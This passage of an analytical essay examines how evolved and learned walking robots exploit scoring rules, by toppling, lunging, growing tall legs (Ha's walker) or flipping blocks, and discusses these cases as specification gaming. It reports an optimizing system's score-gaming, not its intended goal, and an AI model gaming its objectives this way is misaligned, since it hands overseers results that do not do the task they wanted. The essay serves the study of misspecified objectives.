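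distance = n · s + 0.87c.

If its knees buckle instead and it sinks straight down over its leading foot, it gets only n · s. If it topples backward, it gets n · s − 0.87c. With c = 0.9 m and s = 0.4 m, the results are:

| Behavior | Forward distance of center of mass | Forward distance of hindmost foot |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still until time runs out | 0 m | 0 m |
| Dives at once | 0.78 m | 0 m |
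| Takes one step and topples backward | −0.38 m | 0 m |
| Takes one step and buckles | 0.40 m | 0 m |
| Takes one step and dives | 1.18 m | 0 m |
| Takes three steps and buckles | 1.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Takes 25 steps and stays up | 9.8 m | 9.6 m |

The dive needs hardly any control, since a constant signal that tilts the body is enough. A lunge, meaning one step followed by a dive, is only slightly harder. To beat the lunge, a walker that buckles has to take 0.87c/s more steps than the lunging biped, or two more in this example. If its steps are only 0.2 m long, it has to take four more than the biped.

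The lunge is a local optimum because a biped has to hold its legs fairly still to fall forward. A mutation that makes the legs swing may bend the front knee just as the body's weight comes onto it. The offspring then buckles after one step and scores 0.40 m, about a third of its parent's 1.18 m. A biped needs rhythm, timing and some balance to take three steps, and gaining only one of these may lower its score.

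Because its body is fixed, this biped can never get more than 0.78 m from a fall, whereas a tower can gain more by growing taller. Any controller that keeps walking will therefore outscore one that falls. A fix only has to get the population through the early stage, when no controller can manage more than a step or two.

### Bipeds whose legs stopped moving

In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) evolved controllers for a simulated pair of legs joined at the hips. The hips could swing forward and sideways, the knees could bend, and the feet were replaced by small spheres. The physics software came from MathEngine, the company where Taylor and Massey had rebuilt Sims's system. A network of ten artificial neurons set the joints' target angles and received no information from the body.

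Each trial started with the biped upright and lasted up to 50 seconds. It ended early if the center of gravity sank below a set height. The score was the biped's distance from its starting point at that moment,

distance = √(x² + y²),

where x and y are its horizontal coordinates. In each generation, the better half of the 50 controllers replaced the worse half with copies of themselves, so only the order of the scores mattered.

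Reil and Husbands carried out 100 runs of 120 generations. In 10 of them, the best controller stayed up for the full 50 seconds and walked 20.6 m on average. Further trials showed that these controllers could walk indefinitely. In the other 90 runs, even the best controller fell, after an average of 7.9 m. A body of human size could not travel that far just by falling, so at least some of these bipeds must have taken many steps, and the paper does not describe a dive.

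It does describe something similar to the swimmers' single thrust. In most of the failed runs, the biped moved the short distance it covered while its network was settling. All the neurons started with zero activity. Their output changed as they approached a steady state, which moved the legs, and the legs stopped when the output stopped changing.

Reil and Husbands therefore added a reward for cyclic activity, and the share of successful runs rose from 10 to 80 percent. The number of good walkers per hour of computing did not rise nearly as much, because the failed runs had used little computing time. Most of their trials ended early, whereas a biped that stays up uses the full 50 seconds. The new reward also built in some information about how to walk, the kind of help Miconi and Channon tried to avoid by leaving out ready-made oscillators.

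### Rewarding new ways to fall

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried to get past the early falls without rewarding rhythm. Their biped was much like the earlier one but had a ground-contact sensor in each foot. A trial lasted 15 seconds or until the robot fell. They evolved its controllers with NEAT, the algorithm Krčah had also built on, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

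Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of selecting parents. One used the squared distance that the center of mass had moved by the end of the trial, at time T:

fitness = (x(T) − x(0))² + (y(T) − y(0))².

The other was novelty search, which rewards behavior that differs from what the search has already produced. The program recorded the robot's center of mass once a second. If the robot fell, the program used the place where it fell for all the remaining readings. It then squared each reading's offset from the start, keeping the sign, and calculated the difference between two robots as the sum of the squared differences between their lists of results. Robots that differed most from their nearest neighbors, including earlier robots stored in an archive, were the most likely to breed.

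With this method, a dive is valuable only while it is new. A second robot that dives the same way has almost the same list as the first, so it gains little. A robot that takes one step and topples backward travels less far than a diver, but it can still have offspring if no robot has fallen there before, and one of those offspring may take a second step.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 50 times:

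| Result | Selection by distance | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best gait from each run | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Greatest distance in any run | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |
| Type of gait | More than 40% of runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps | 80% of runs found rhythmic gaits |
| Average number of connections in the best networks | 273 | 88 |

Only three of the 50 runs that selected for distance produced a gait that went farther than 4 m, roughly the average for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley attributed the gaits of fewer than four steps to local optima. Random controllers and their slightly altered offspring tend to fall, so a useful rhythm can appear and then disappear because the robot with it also falls.

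Novelty search did not select for distance directly, but its measure of behavior may have favored robots that traveled far. Because the program squared the offsets, moving from 4 to 5 m changed an entry in the list by 9, while moving from 0 to 1 m changed it by 1. This left more room for new behavior far from the start than close to it.

Novelty search also works less well when there are many useless ways to be different. In another of Lehman and Stanley's experiments, simulated robots had to find their way through a maze. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs, but after the experimenters removed two of the outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100. The robots could now do something new by wandering off in a different direction. Selection by distance to the goal was no better, succeeding in 3 of 40 runs before the walls were removed and 2 of 100 afterward.

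Novelty search's advantage on the biped task may not be general either. In *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a course paper inspired by the 2011 study, NEAT with ordinary distance-based selection substantially outperformed novelty search in every experiment. This is weaker evidence than the published study, which ran each method 50 times, but it is a reason not to assume that novelty search reliably prevents diving.

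### Ending the trial at a fall

Both biped experiments ended a trial when the robot fell. This saves computing time and prevents a fallen robot from scoring by crawling, but the robot keeps the distance it gained on the way down. If the cut-off is a fraction q of the standing height of the center of mass, then

gain from a dive = c · √(1 − q²).

With c = 0.9 m, the diver still gains 0.78 m if the cut-off is at half height, 0.54 m if it is at 80 percent, and 0.28 m if it is at 95 percent.

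A strict cut-off also restricts walking. A straight-legged biped's hips are lower when its feet are apart than when they are together. If its weight is at hip height, the longest step it can take without ending the trial is 2c · √(1 − q²), exactly twice the gain from a dive. The 95 percent cut-off therefore rules out steps longer than 0.56 m. A cut-off strict enough to remove all gain from diving would also rule out any stiff-legged step.

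Ending a trial early can even increase the reward for diving if the score is average speed. Suppose the same biped starts with a forward lean of 10 degrees and topples. It reaches the half-height cut-off in about 0.8 seconds, and its center of mass moves 0.62 m. Dividing that distance by the elapsed time gives a score of about 0.8 m/s, roughly twice the average speed of Reil and Husbands's stable walkers. Dividing it by the full 50 seconds gives only 0.012 m/s.

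A different tracked point removes more of the reward. Allen and Faloutsos, in *Complex Networks of Simple Neurons for Bipedal Locomotion*, evolved controllers for a simulated robot with human proportions and scored it by the position of its hindmost foot:

fitness = k · max(|d · u|, ε).

Here d is the arrow from the starting position to the hindmost foot, u is again the wanted direction, k is a scaling constant and ε is a small minimum score. A trial ended when the robot's waist sank below half its starting height. Allen and Faloutsos did not explain why they chose the hindmost foot, but the last column of the earlier table shows the advantage. A biped that lunges or dives over planted feet scores almost nothing, because its rear foot is still at the start.

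The drawback is that a good first step scores nothing either. The robot has to bring its rear foot forward as well before it scores, so the first generations may have nothing to select. Allen and Faloutsos helped their robots through this stage with a simulated harness that held them up and pushed them toward a normal walking speed. In generation g, the strength of the harness was

1 − sin(π/2 · g/150).

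It was therefore down to half strength by generation 50 and 13 percent by generation 100, and it was gone by generation 150.

In 28 of 30 runs, evolution found a controller that could walk at least 2 m upright. The two failures involved the heaviest and shortest bodies. The best controllers walked up to 10 m, but none could walk indefinitely. Some runs produced unexpected gaits, such as hopping on one leg. More complicated fitness functions did no better. Because all these robots also had the harness, the results do not show how much the choice of foot contributed.

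### Rewarding an upright body

Another way to discourage falls is to reward upright posture. In *Emergent Morphology*, Jeffrey Ventrella evolved animated creatures whose bodies could change, and he added a reward to the locomotion score that was proportional to the average height of the head. Many of the creatures became more upright, and some looked almost human except for a large, kangaroo-like tail. They propped themselves on it like a third leg and ambled awkwardly.

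The tail was a sensible solution because these creatures could not sense when they were losing their balance, which made sustained walking on two legs nearly impossible. The reward depended only on the height of the head, and a third support kept the head up more easily than balancing did. Another population with the same kind of reward evolved a six-legged, horse-shaped creature that walked sideways like a crab.

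Ventrella also penalized head movement in proportion to the length of the path the head traced. When he made the penalty too large, the population stopped moving, because a creature can't walk without moving its head. For example, if a creature earns one point per meter and its head travels 1.3 m for each meter of progress, a penalty of more than 0.77 points per meter of head movement makes walking score worse than standing still. With smaller penalties, other parts of the body evolved to keep the head steady as well as to move the creature.

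Ventrella, in *Evolving Vestibular Bipedal Locomotion with Spring-Mass Tetrahedra*, later gave bipeds a simple sense of balance. Their bodies consisted of points joined by springs, with a set layout but adjustable proportions. Some springs also worked as sensors, one for tilt and another for the direction of a moving target. The score was

fitness = (F + U)/2 − E.

F measured how closely the creature followed the target on average, U was the fraction of the trial it spent upright, and E penalized wasted energy. The trial ended when any part other than a foot touched the ground.

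Under this formula, an early dive scores worse than standing still. A creature that stands still for the whole trial has U = 1, and F = 0 because it gets no closer to the target, so it scores about 0.5. One that lunges toward the target and falls after a twentieth of the trial gets only 0.025 from U. Even with an F of 0.1 for the short time it was moving, its total is less than 0.08.

Standing still could become a new local optimum, but a creature that can already balance scores higher for any progress toward the target, as long as it stays upright. The populations evolved balance first, then progress toward the target. In a typical run, the upright score quickly neared its maximum while the target score lagged. Several of the more complex bodies evolved gaits that resembled human walking. The simplest biped only hopped and turned poorly, and about half the attempts to evolve it failed.

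Some unstable creatures still got high early scores for following the target because they happened to bounce around near it for long enough. Ventrella therefore subtracted 0.0001 from every creature's score each time the program added a new creature. After 5,000 additions, a quarter of a typical run, a lucky creature had lost 0.5 points and could no longer compete with steadier newcomers.

### Penalizing falls

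A direct penalty for falling can make a controller too careful. In the 2017 Learning to Run challenge, teams trained a simulated human skeleton to run as far as possible in 10 seconds while avoiding obstacles. The skeleton's design was fixed, and the controller set its muscle activity. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects the methods of eight teams. Most of them used reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but the same trade-off between running faster and staying upright applied to their controllers.

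Henryk Michalewski, Piotr Miłoś and Błażej Osiński tried an explicit penalty for falling. This produced what they called an "ultra-cautious agent", which always completed the trial but had a much lower average speed. They did not report that speed or the size of the penalty.

A penalty for falling can make a slow runner outscore a faster one. Suppose a fast runner covers 40 m if it stays up but falls halfway in a quarter of its trials, so it averages 35 m. A slow runner covers 20 m and never falls. If each fall subtracts 60 m from the score, both average 20 m, and with any larger penalty the slow runner scores higher. If the experimenter only wants distance, even a penalty of 10 m per fall makes the fast runner's score too low.

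A bonus for staying up can have a similar effect. Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik gave their skeleton 0.01 points for every time step it survived, partly to help it take its first step. With an evolutionary training method, the skeleton ended up standing still for all 1,000 steps and collecting about 10 points. With a different learning algorithm, their best skeleton ran 18.6 m. The bonus rewarded standing still, but whether the skeleton got stuck doing that also depended on the training method.

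One controller lost speed for a reason other than a penalty. Anton Pechenko trained it to run about 37 m, then continued its training with a different optimization method. The skeleton became better at avoiding falls and crossing obstacles, but it slowed down and its score dropped to 26 m.

Zhewei Huang and Shuchang Zhou reduced falls without changing the reward. They noticed that a single bad action could put the skeleton into a state from which it almost never recovered. The part of their system that estimated future reward usually detected such an action but had no alternative to choose. They therefore had ten trained controllers each propose an action and picked the best by averaging the predictions of ten reward estimators. The skeleton didn't have to run more slowly to fall less often. Falls in 100 tests dropped from 25 to 4, while the average score rose from 32.1 to 39.3.

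The 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues used no fall penalty and no bonus for staying upright. Under the training rule that ended a trial when the walker fell, a dive could still earn reward, because rewarding forward velocity at each moment amounts to rewarding the total distance moved forward.

But a robot that falls also loses any reward it could have earned in the rest of the trial. A robot that can walk at 0.4 m/s loses 16 m of progress if it falls with 40 seconds left, while one that can't walk yet loses nothing. The rule therefore does little to discourage falling until a robot can walk well. Under the other rule, a robot could still earn rewards after a fall by crawling or getting up, which may be one reason the two rules ranked the bodies so differently.

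## Ha's tall walker and later systems that design body and controller together

A biped with a fixed body can travel only about a leg's length by falling. In 2018 David Ha, a researcher at Google Brain, let a learning algorithm adjust the legs of a standard two-legged test robot along with its controller. With limits on leg size, the robot walked slightly better. When Ha removed the limits, the algorithm produced an extremely tall robot that fell over and landed at the end of the course.

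### One list of numbers for body and controller

Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, put the dimensions of the body into the same list of numbers as the weights of the neural network that controlled it. For each number w in the list, the algorithm kept a mean μ and a spread σ. It then repeated three steps:

1. It drew 192 complete lists at random from these means and spreads.
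2. It built a robot from each list, ran 16 trials with it and averaged the total reward, R.
3. It moved each mean toward the values that had gone with high rewards.

The size of the move in the last step is proportional to

average over the 192 robots of R · (w − μ) / σ².

If robots with longer legs earn more reward, the mean leg length rises, regardless of why they earn it. Ha notes that the method is closely related to evolution strategies (a family of evolutionary algorithms) that do not copy the best individuals unchanged into the next generation.

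The algorithm could not add or remove parts. Each dimension was the original value multiplied by

1 + 0.75 · tanh(w),

which always lies between 0.25 and 1.75. A leg part could therefore shrink to a quarter of its original length or grow by three quarters. The density of the material and the settings of the joint motors stayed the same.

Ha tried this on a four-legged robot called the Ant and on the two-legged walker, which had an easy course and one with obstacles. In the run he presents in most detail, the Ant scored 3447 with its original body and 5789 with a learned one. These figures are reward points, averaged over 100 trials. He also repeated every experiment ten times:

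| Robot and course | Original body, mean of 10 runs | Learned body, mean of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3139 | 5267 |
| Two-legged walker, easy course | 345 | 354 |
| Two-legged walker, obstacle course | 300 | 326 |

The Ant's improvement is convincing, since even the worst of the ten learned bodies (4427) beat the best run with the original body (3447). On the obstacle course, the main benefit was faster learning. The walker with adjustable legs solved it in about 12 hours of computing, compared with 40 for the original.

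### The walker that fell to the finish

The paper *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* warns only that unrealistic designs can appear without the size limits, and refers readers to a "Bloopers" section on its website. That section describes what happened when Ha removed the limits. The algorithm usually lengthened the rear legs early in training, so that the robot tumbled farther along the course. Ha also replaced the scaling factor with exp(w), which has no upper limit, and this made it easier for the algorithm to find an extremely tall walker that "solves" the task by falling over.

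Ha did run the experiment, and he shows both results in captioned illustrations. But he calls them "negative results" and doesn't give the robot's height, its score or the number of runs. The results are good evidence that the loophole exists but weak evidence of how often an algorithm finds it. The robot lands "at the exit" in the web page's text but "near the exit" in the caption, a small difference that could change the score by about 100 points.

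### When one fall beats a walk

The walking task came from a public collection of test problems. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), a study that used a modified version of the task with a fixed body, gives the reward for each time step:

130 · Δx − 5 · (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 · (motor torque).

The hull is the block on top of the legs. If the robot falls, the reward for that step is −100 instead, and the trial ends.

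The formula does not specify the unit of Δx. Docs.rs' *gmgn 0.4.3*, a port of the task's code to another programming language, divides the hull's horizontal position by 30 before multiplying by 130, so one unit of length in the simulation is worth about 4.33 points. The hull starts 84 units from the finish line, which makes the whole course worth 364 points before deductions. Without the division, it would be worth 10,920 points. The 364-point total agrees with Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, the task's documentation page, which gives a total of "300+ points up to the far end." It is also consistent with the scores of Ha's best walkers on the easy course, which were 347 with the original legs and 359 with learned ones.

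The original legs are 2.27 units long. Suppose a robot has stiff legs of length h and falls forward as one piece while its feet stay in place. The hull travels h units forward and turns by 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. If it lands before the finish line and the motors use no torque, then

score = 4.33h − 5 · π/2 − 100 ≈ 4.33h − 108.

If h is greater than 84, the hull crosses the line while still in the air. The code ends the trial as soon as it crosses, so the hull never hits the ground and the robot avoids the penalty.

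| Leg length | Multiple of original | Score for falling at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 units | 1 | −98 |
| 3.97 units (Ha's limit) | 1.75 | −91 |
| 24.9 units | 11 | 0 |
| 50 units | 22 | 109 |
| 80 units | 35 | 239 |
| 90 units | 40 | 358 |

A robot with 80-unit legs lands 4 units short of the line and scores 239, far below the 300 points needed to solve the task. With 90-unit legs, it crosses the line about 32 units above the ground and scores as much as Ha's best walker. Its motors might have to work to keep the legs straight. A fall of this size takes roughly 10 seconds from a starting lean of 3 degrees, and running all four motors at full strength for that long would deduct about 56 points, which would still leave the robot with about 302.

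A fall that ends short of the finish line never earns more than 256 points, so it cannot beat a robot that walks the whole course, but it can beat one that walks only part of it. If a robot with the original legs walks 20 units and then falls, a robot with legs slightly longer than 22 units scores higher by falling immediately. A robot that walks half the course and is still upright when time runs out earns 182 points, minus the deduction for using its motors. A falling robot needs legs about 67 units long to match that.

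The 100-point penalty does little to stop legs from growing early in training, because nearly every robot falls at that stage and loses the same 100 points. Their scores then differ mainly by distance, and each extra unit of leg adds about 4.33 points. This explanation fits Ha's observation that longer rear legs appeared during the initial learning phase.

Standing still can also score badly, because the robot loses points for using its motors. Running all four at full strength for all 1,600 time steps would deduct 179 points. A robot with the original legs that stood for the whole trial using more than about 55 percent of that effort would score below −98, which is worse than if it fell at once.

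The exponential scaling factor made growth easier still. When w rises by 0.1, the leg becomes 10.5 percent longer, whatever its current length. This gives a falling robot about 1 more point at the original leg length and 23 more at 50 units. Sims's mutations also changed block sizes in proportion to their current size, so growth sped up in much the same way. The score nearly stops rising once the hull can reach the finish line, since longer legs then only reduce the deduction for tilt. This would explain why Ha's robot was tall enough to land at the exit and, as far as his description goes, no taller.

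### What limits on size prevent and what they exclude

Ha's limits cap leg length at 3.97 units, so a robot that falls from full height gains only about 7 points more than one that falls from the original height. Walking the course earns about 350 points. The learned walker on the easy course clearly did not fall, because its score varied by only 0.2 points over 100 trials.

A looser limit on leg length, if still below 11 times the original, would also have kept an immediate fall from scoring above zero. But early in training, robots that fell would still have scored higher if they had longer legs. At five times the original length, an immediate fall scores −59, 39 points more than with the original legs.

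In a walking test without a fall penalty, the limit has to be tighter. Over an evaluation window of length T, a crawler with speed v outscores a toppling rod of height h only if

h < 2vT.

The limit is 4 m for a crawler that moves at 0.2 m/s for 10 seconds, but it would have to be 0.4 m to protect an early crawler that manages only 0.02 m/s. Protecting the first clumsy movers therefore means ruling out many large bodies that might later have walked well. A limit that starts low and rises as the population improves would avoid some of this loss, but it would let towers back in if it rose before good walkers appeared.

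Ha's results suggest that his limits on leg size excluded useful designs. Each part of the walker's legs was originally 34 units long in his table, and the upper limit was 175 percent of that, or 59.5. On the obstacle course, the two parts of one leg grew to 59.3 and 58.9. On the easy course, all four parts became as thin as the rules allowed. The Ant's legs also ended up close to the limits, with some parts 174 percent as long as the originals and others only a quarter as thick. When an algorithm stops at a limit, legs just beyond it may score even higher, but the score alone would not show whether they walk or are a step toward a tower that scores by falling.

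The limits also exclude completely different kinds of bodies. Ha's web page gives the example of a large ball, which would roll faster than the best two-legged walkers. The ball is a good solution if the aim is to cross the ground quickly, but it is useless to a game designer who needs a particular two-legged character, which is the case Ha had in mind. Whether a size limit is a drawback therefore depends on why the experimenter is evolving a body.

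Limits on individual parts work only if the number of parts is also fixed. Ha's walker always had two parts per leg. Sims's creatures could repeat a block along a chain, so a tower of small blocks would have passed a limit on block size. A program that can add parts needs a limit on the size of the whole body.

In a separate experiment, Ha rewarded small legs directly by multiplying the reward by

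1 + log(original leg area / new leg area).

With this factor, the walker solved the easy course using 8 percent of the original leg area. In Ha's figures, every leg part is exactly a quarter of its original width, the lower limit under the 75 percent rule. This contradicts a Gizmodo article that said the walker no longer had to obey the rule in this test.

Without the size limits, this reward, which was meant to shrink the legs, could have favored large robots that fall. If the logarithm is natural, the factor becomes negative once the legs have more than about 2.7 times their original area. Legs that are five times as long and equally wide give a factor of −0.61. An immediate fall that would normally score −59 then scores +36, and a successful walk scores less than zero. Ha's limits allowed at most 3.06 times the original area, where the factor is only −0.12, and he reports no robot that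 benefited from the change of sign.

### Dividing distance by body length

An experimenter could instead leave body size free and divide the distance by the length of the body. For a toppling rod of height h,

score = (h/2) / h = 1/2,

however tall it is. A mutation that makes the rod taller no longer helps. Ha's robot would also have nothing to gain from longer legs. Its hull moves one leg length in a fall, while the original walker covers 37 leg lengths on its way to the finish.

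Falling still scores after the division. A fall that scores half a body length beats a 5 m crawler that covers 2 m, or 0.4 body lengths, and it beats most random creatures in a first generation. The division removes the reward for height, but falling keeps its early advantage over weak walkers, as it does with bipeds whose bodies are fixed.

The definition of length also matters. If the program measures length as the ground the body covers at the start, an upright rod is only as long as it is thick. The table compares dividing by this starting length with dividing by the greatest length the body reaches during the test. The chain in the table is the eight-link zigzag that unfolds from an anchored end.

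| Body | Distance of center of mass | Divided by length along the ground at the start | Divided by greatest length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rod, 4 m tall and 10 cm thick, topples | 2 m | 20 | 0.5 |
| Rod, 10 m tall and 10 cm thick, topples | 5 m | 50 | 0.5 |
| Chain, unfolds from 0.5 m to 4 m | 1.75 m | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| Crawler, 1 m long | 2 m | 2 | 2 |
| Crawler, 5 m long | 2 m | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If length is measured along the ground at the start, the 10 m rod scores 25 times as much as the short crawler, so the repair makes the loophole worse. Using the greatest length the body reaches during the test is safer, but the program has to track the body throughout the test to find it.

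Even with the right length, dividing by length favors small bodies. Walkers that move in the same way tend to have speeds proportional to the square root of their leg length, so a walker shrunk to a quarter of its size moves half as fast but covers twice as many body lengths per second. Small bodies also gain more from accidents at the start. A robot 5 cm long that slides 10 cm when dropped onto the floor scores 2 body lengths, the same as the 1 m crawler in the table. A program that divides by length therefore needs a minimum size, and probably a settling period too.

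Dividing by length suits an experimenter comparing gaits across sizes, but it is a poor choice for a robot that has to cover a certain distance, because a large body that gets there quickly can score less than a tiny one that never gets there.

### Scoring practice in newer systems

Descriptions of a toppling robot as plain as Ha's are hard to find in later work on co-design. However, the published scoring rules show how much a fall could add to the score, and several include some safeguard against rewarding falls.

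A grid limits the size of the robots built from its cells. On Mertan and Cheney's three-by-three grid, a column one cell wide and three cells high moves its center only 2 cells when it tips over its edge, so a robot has to travel very little to beat that distance.

*Evolution Gym* (2022) is a collection of test tasks for soft robots of this kind. In two of the tasks, walking down stairs and crossing bumpy ground, a robot earns reward for forward displacement and 2 more points for reaching the end. If it turns more than 90 degrees from its starting orientation, it loses 3 points and the trial restarts. The task descriptions give no reason for this penalty.

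The penalty does not fully protect against toppling. A tower that falls on level ground turns by 90 degrees and stops, so it may never exceed the limit. To exceed it, the tower would have to keep rolling or land on lower ground, as it might on the stairs. When the penalty does apply, it cancels 3 units of forward movement, and a thin tower would have to be more than 6 units tall for its center to gain that much by falling.

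Another approach is to reward the robot for keeping its posture. *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution* (2022) adds four rewards together:

r = pose + velocity + efficiency + alive.

The pose reward is for holding a stable initial pose while moving, so a robot that topples would gain velocity but lose some of this reward. The robot loses the alive reward only when it leaves the scene, so it can keep that reward while lying on the floor. The reward function also penalizes joints that are stuck at the end of their range. This could help against a different trick, since some single-thrust swimmers moved by swinging a joint once and leaving it at its limit. Whether the protection works depends on the relative sizes of the four rewards, and a balance that suits one body may fail for a much taller one.

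A test problem may itself limit the walker's height. The Farama Foundation's documentation describes another two-legged walker, which runs in the physics program MuJoCo. By default, its trial ends when the height of its torso leaves the range from 0.8 to 2, or when the torso tilts by more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. If a stiff walker starts with its torso at the maximum height and topples, the torso moves only about 1.7 units forward before the tilt limit ends the trial.

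This is an effective defense against towers, but the designers of the task chose the range for one body. A program that alters bodies within this task would reject a walker with a torso 2.5 units high, even if it walked perfectly, and a good crawler whose torso stayed below 0.8. To allow such bodies, the experimenter has to change the range, and raising the upper limit makes falls more valuable again.

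In 2025 and 2026, several groups used large language models to propose the bodies. This work quickly became part of mainstream robotics and machine learning research. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026), a co-design system, cites language-model projects from two of the fields' major conferences that year.

*Debate2Create* (2025) uses two language-model agents. A design agent proposes changes to a robot's body, and a control agent criticizes them and writes the reward code. The system then trains and tests the robot on MuJoCo walking tasks. Because the reward changes along with the body, a loophole could enter in two places. The generated reward might favor falling while the controller learns, or the final test might give a fallen robot a good score.

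*Debate2Create* treats it as a good sign that its generated rewards captured principles of locomotion that carry over to other bodies, "rather than morphology-specific hacks." Such transfer is useful evidence that a reward doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one body. It would be less useful for ruling out toppling, because a reward that favors falling can work on any tall body.

*RoboMoRe* (2025) also uses a language model to write both body designs and reward functions. It ranks the results by walking distance, its measure of fitness, and evaluates each design 100 times. An ant-like robot scored 108.83, 59.94, 37.39 and 5.13 under four conditions. A toppling rod would have to be about 218 units tall for its center to move 108.83 units, so falling cannot explain the highest score. A rod about 10 units tall would be enough to match the lowest.

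One of *RoboMoRe*'s successful designs had long, slender legs and a high center of gravity, and did especially well at jumping. The same traits can also help a body gain distance by falling, so a recording of the movement should be checked before a high distance score is attributed to a better gait. The repeated evaluations would not rule out falling, since a tall body can fall the same way in each of 100 trials.

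The language model may have little chance of detecting a fall. *RoboMoRe* prompts it with earlier body dimensions and their fitness values to generate new dimensions that score higher. A robot that covered 5 units by toppling would be listed only as a set of leg lengths and the number 5. The model could identify the legs as absurdly long, but the fitness value would favor making them longer.

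## What the cases are taken to show about misspecified objectives

Ha presented his falling walker as a blooper. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, the web page for his video of the project, Sims (1994) also offers outtakes, which he describes as "unexpected methods of cheating." Other writers have treated such creatures as evidence of what happens when a program optimizes a number instead of a person's aim. They disagree about whether there is a fault and, if so, where it lies.

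### Misspecified scores and creative solutions

Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four groups. They put Sims's toppling creatures and Krčah's somersaulting poles under misspecified fitness functions, where experimenters rewarded something other than what they thought they were rewarding. The other three groups cover exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and results that resemble living things.

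They compare the first group to Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, two related observations about human institutions. Roughly, a number becomes a less reliable measure once people are under pressure to raise it. A school judged by exam results, for example, may teach little except how to pass the exam.

The comparison fits Krčah's jumpers fairly well. Among small hoppers, the height of the center of gravity was a reasonable guide to jumping, and it failed only when the search reached tall towers. The comparison fits Sims's first walking test less clearly. Bodies that fall arise by chance far more often than bodies that walk, so average ground velocity was probably already a poor guide to walking in the first generation. Selection then made it a worse guide by making the bodies taller.

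Misspecification also explains only some of these cases. Sims's original score favored towers that fell over, no matter how good the search was. A 50 m rod that starts with a one-degree lean lands just within his 10 seconds and averages 2.5 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. In two other cases, the search failed at least as much as the score did. Taylor and Massey's swimmers would have gone farther if they had kept thrusting. Reil and Husbands's score ranked steady walking above falling, but 90 of their 100 runs never reached steady walking.

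Lehman and colleagues also call such results creative, using a standard definition that requires something to be both original and effective. A somersaulting pole is original. It is effective at raising Krčah's fitness score but useless for jumping, so whether it counts as creative depends on whether the goal is a high score or jumping.

A six-legged robot in the same collection shows how much depends on the experimenter's purpose. Antoine Cully's team wanted a wide range of gaits that the robot could use if it was damaged. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected to find none for the case in which no foot touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

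Like Krčah's pole, this robot met a condition about its feet by turning upside down. Lehman and colleagues still class it as a valid solution, which is reasonable because it kept traveling without using its feet. It qualified only because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had settled into its gait. Ignoring the start of a trial, which served to exclude falls in other cases, allowed a useful and unexpected solution here.

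### The cases as specification gaming

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna began a public list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 with 30 entries. Two years later the list had about 60, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, described what they thought the examples had in common. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, describes Sims's case this way: "Creatures bred for speed grow really tall and generate high velocities by falling over." The entry for Krčah's case describes his second score and continues: "The creatures developed a long vertical pole and flipped over instead of jumping." A third entry covers Ha's walker and its extremely long legs.

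These summaries are fair, although the first cites Sims's 1994 paper for tall bodies that only the 2018 account describes. They also leave out what happened after the exploit. The entry on falling, for example, omits that Sims changed his test and then evolved walkers.

The list covers more than faulty scores. Of its seven entries labeled "evolved creatures," two are the measurement loopholes just quoted, four involve errors in simulated physics, and one describes a game in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. Krakovna and colleagues group these cases together because they count the training environment as part of the task specification. They treat a physics bug mainly as an example of a false assumption that a program can exploit. Toppling also fits this definition, because Sims's first test worked as intended only if a body had no useful energy in its starting pose.

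The closest parallel to Krčah's pole in their article is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Krčah had made the same mistake of tracking a part that was at the bottom only while the object stayed upright. The mistake is not limited to evolution, since the arm learned by reinforcement learning and its body did not evolve.

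Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to become more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The evolved creatures only partly support this. Krčah's pole had to kick and turn over, a more elaborate trick than standing still as a tower. But most of the falls were simple tricks that won because the search had not yet produced anything that could walk. A better search would get Reil and Husbands's bipeds walking sooner, but under Sims's original score it would also find taller towers sooner.

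Krakovna has found the list useful for answering people who commonly respond to a single example by saying that one can just close the loophole. She argues that 50 examples make it easier to see that this approach does not scale. Krčah's first correction supports her argument, since it led to a larger false improvement. Sims, however, reported no further trouble with falling walkers after he introduced the settling period.

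### Hayles on the designer's taste

N. Katherine Hayles, then a professor of English at the University of California, Los Angeles, interprets the cases differently in *The Power of Simulation*. She argues that a designer's intentions are implicit in the fitness criteria and become explicit when he intervenes to encourage "interesting" creatures and prohibit "inelegant" ones.

In his paper on the contests, Sims called falling onto the cube "inelegant". He also tried several ways of pairing opponents, judged the results subjectively and found them most "interesting" when every creature faced the previous generation's best.

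Hayles concludes that nobody can understand the evolved programs in isolation, because the designer, the simulated world, the creatures, the computer and the viewer form a single system, and human intentions affect all of it. She uses this to defend people who watch the video and cheer for the creatures as if the creatures wanted to win. Sims, unlike the creatures, had desires, and he chose their tasks and displayed their bodies in ways that invite viewers to imagine that the creatures have desires too.

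She gets some details wrong. Her account includes the unsupported story that exceptionally tall creatures won contests by falling on the cube, and it wrongly says that Sims limited the creatures' height.

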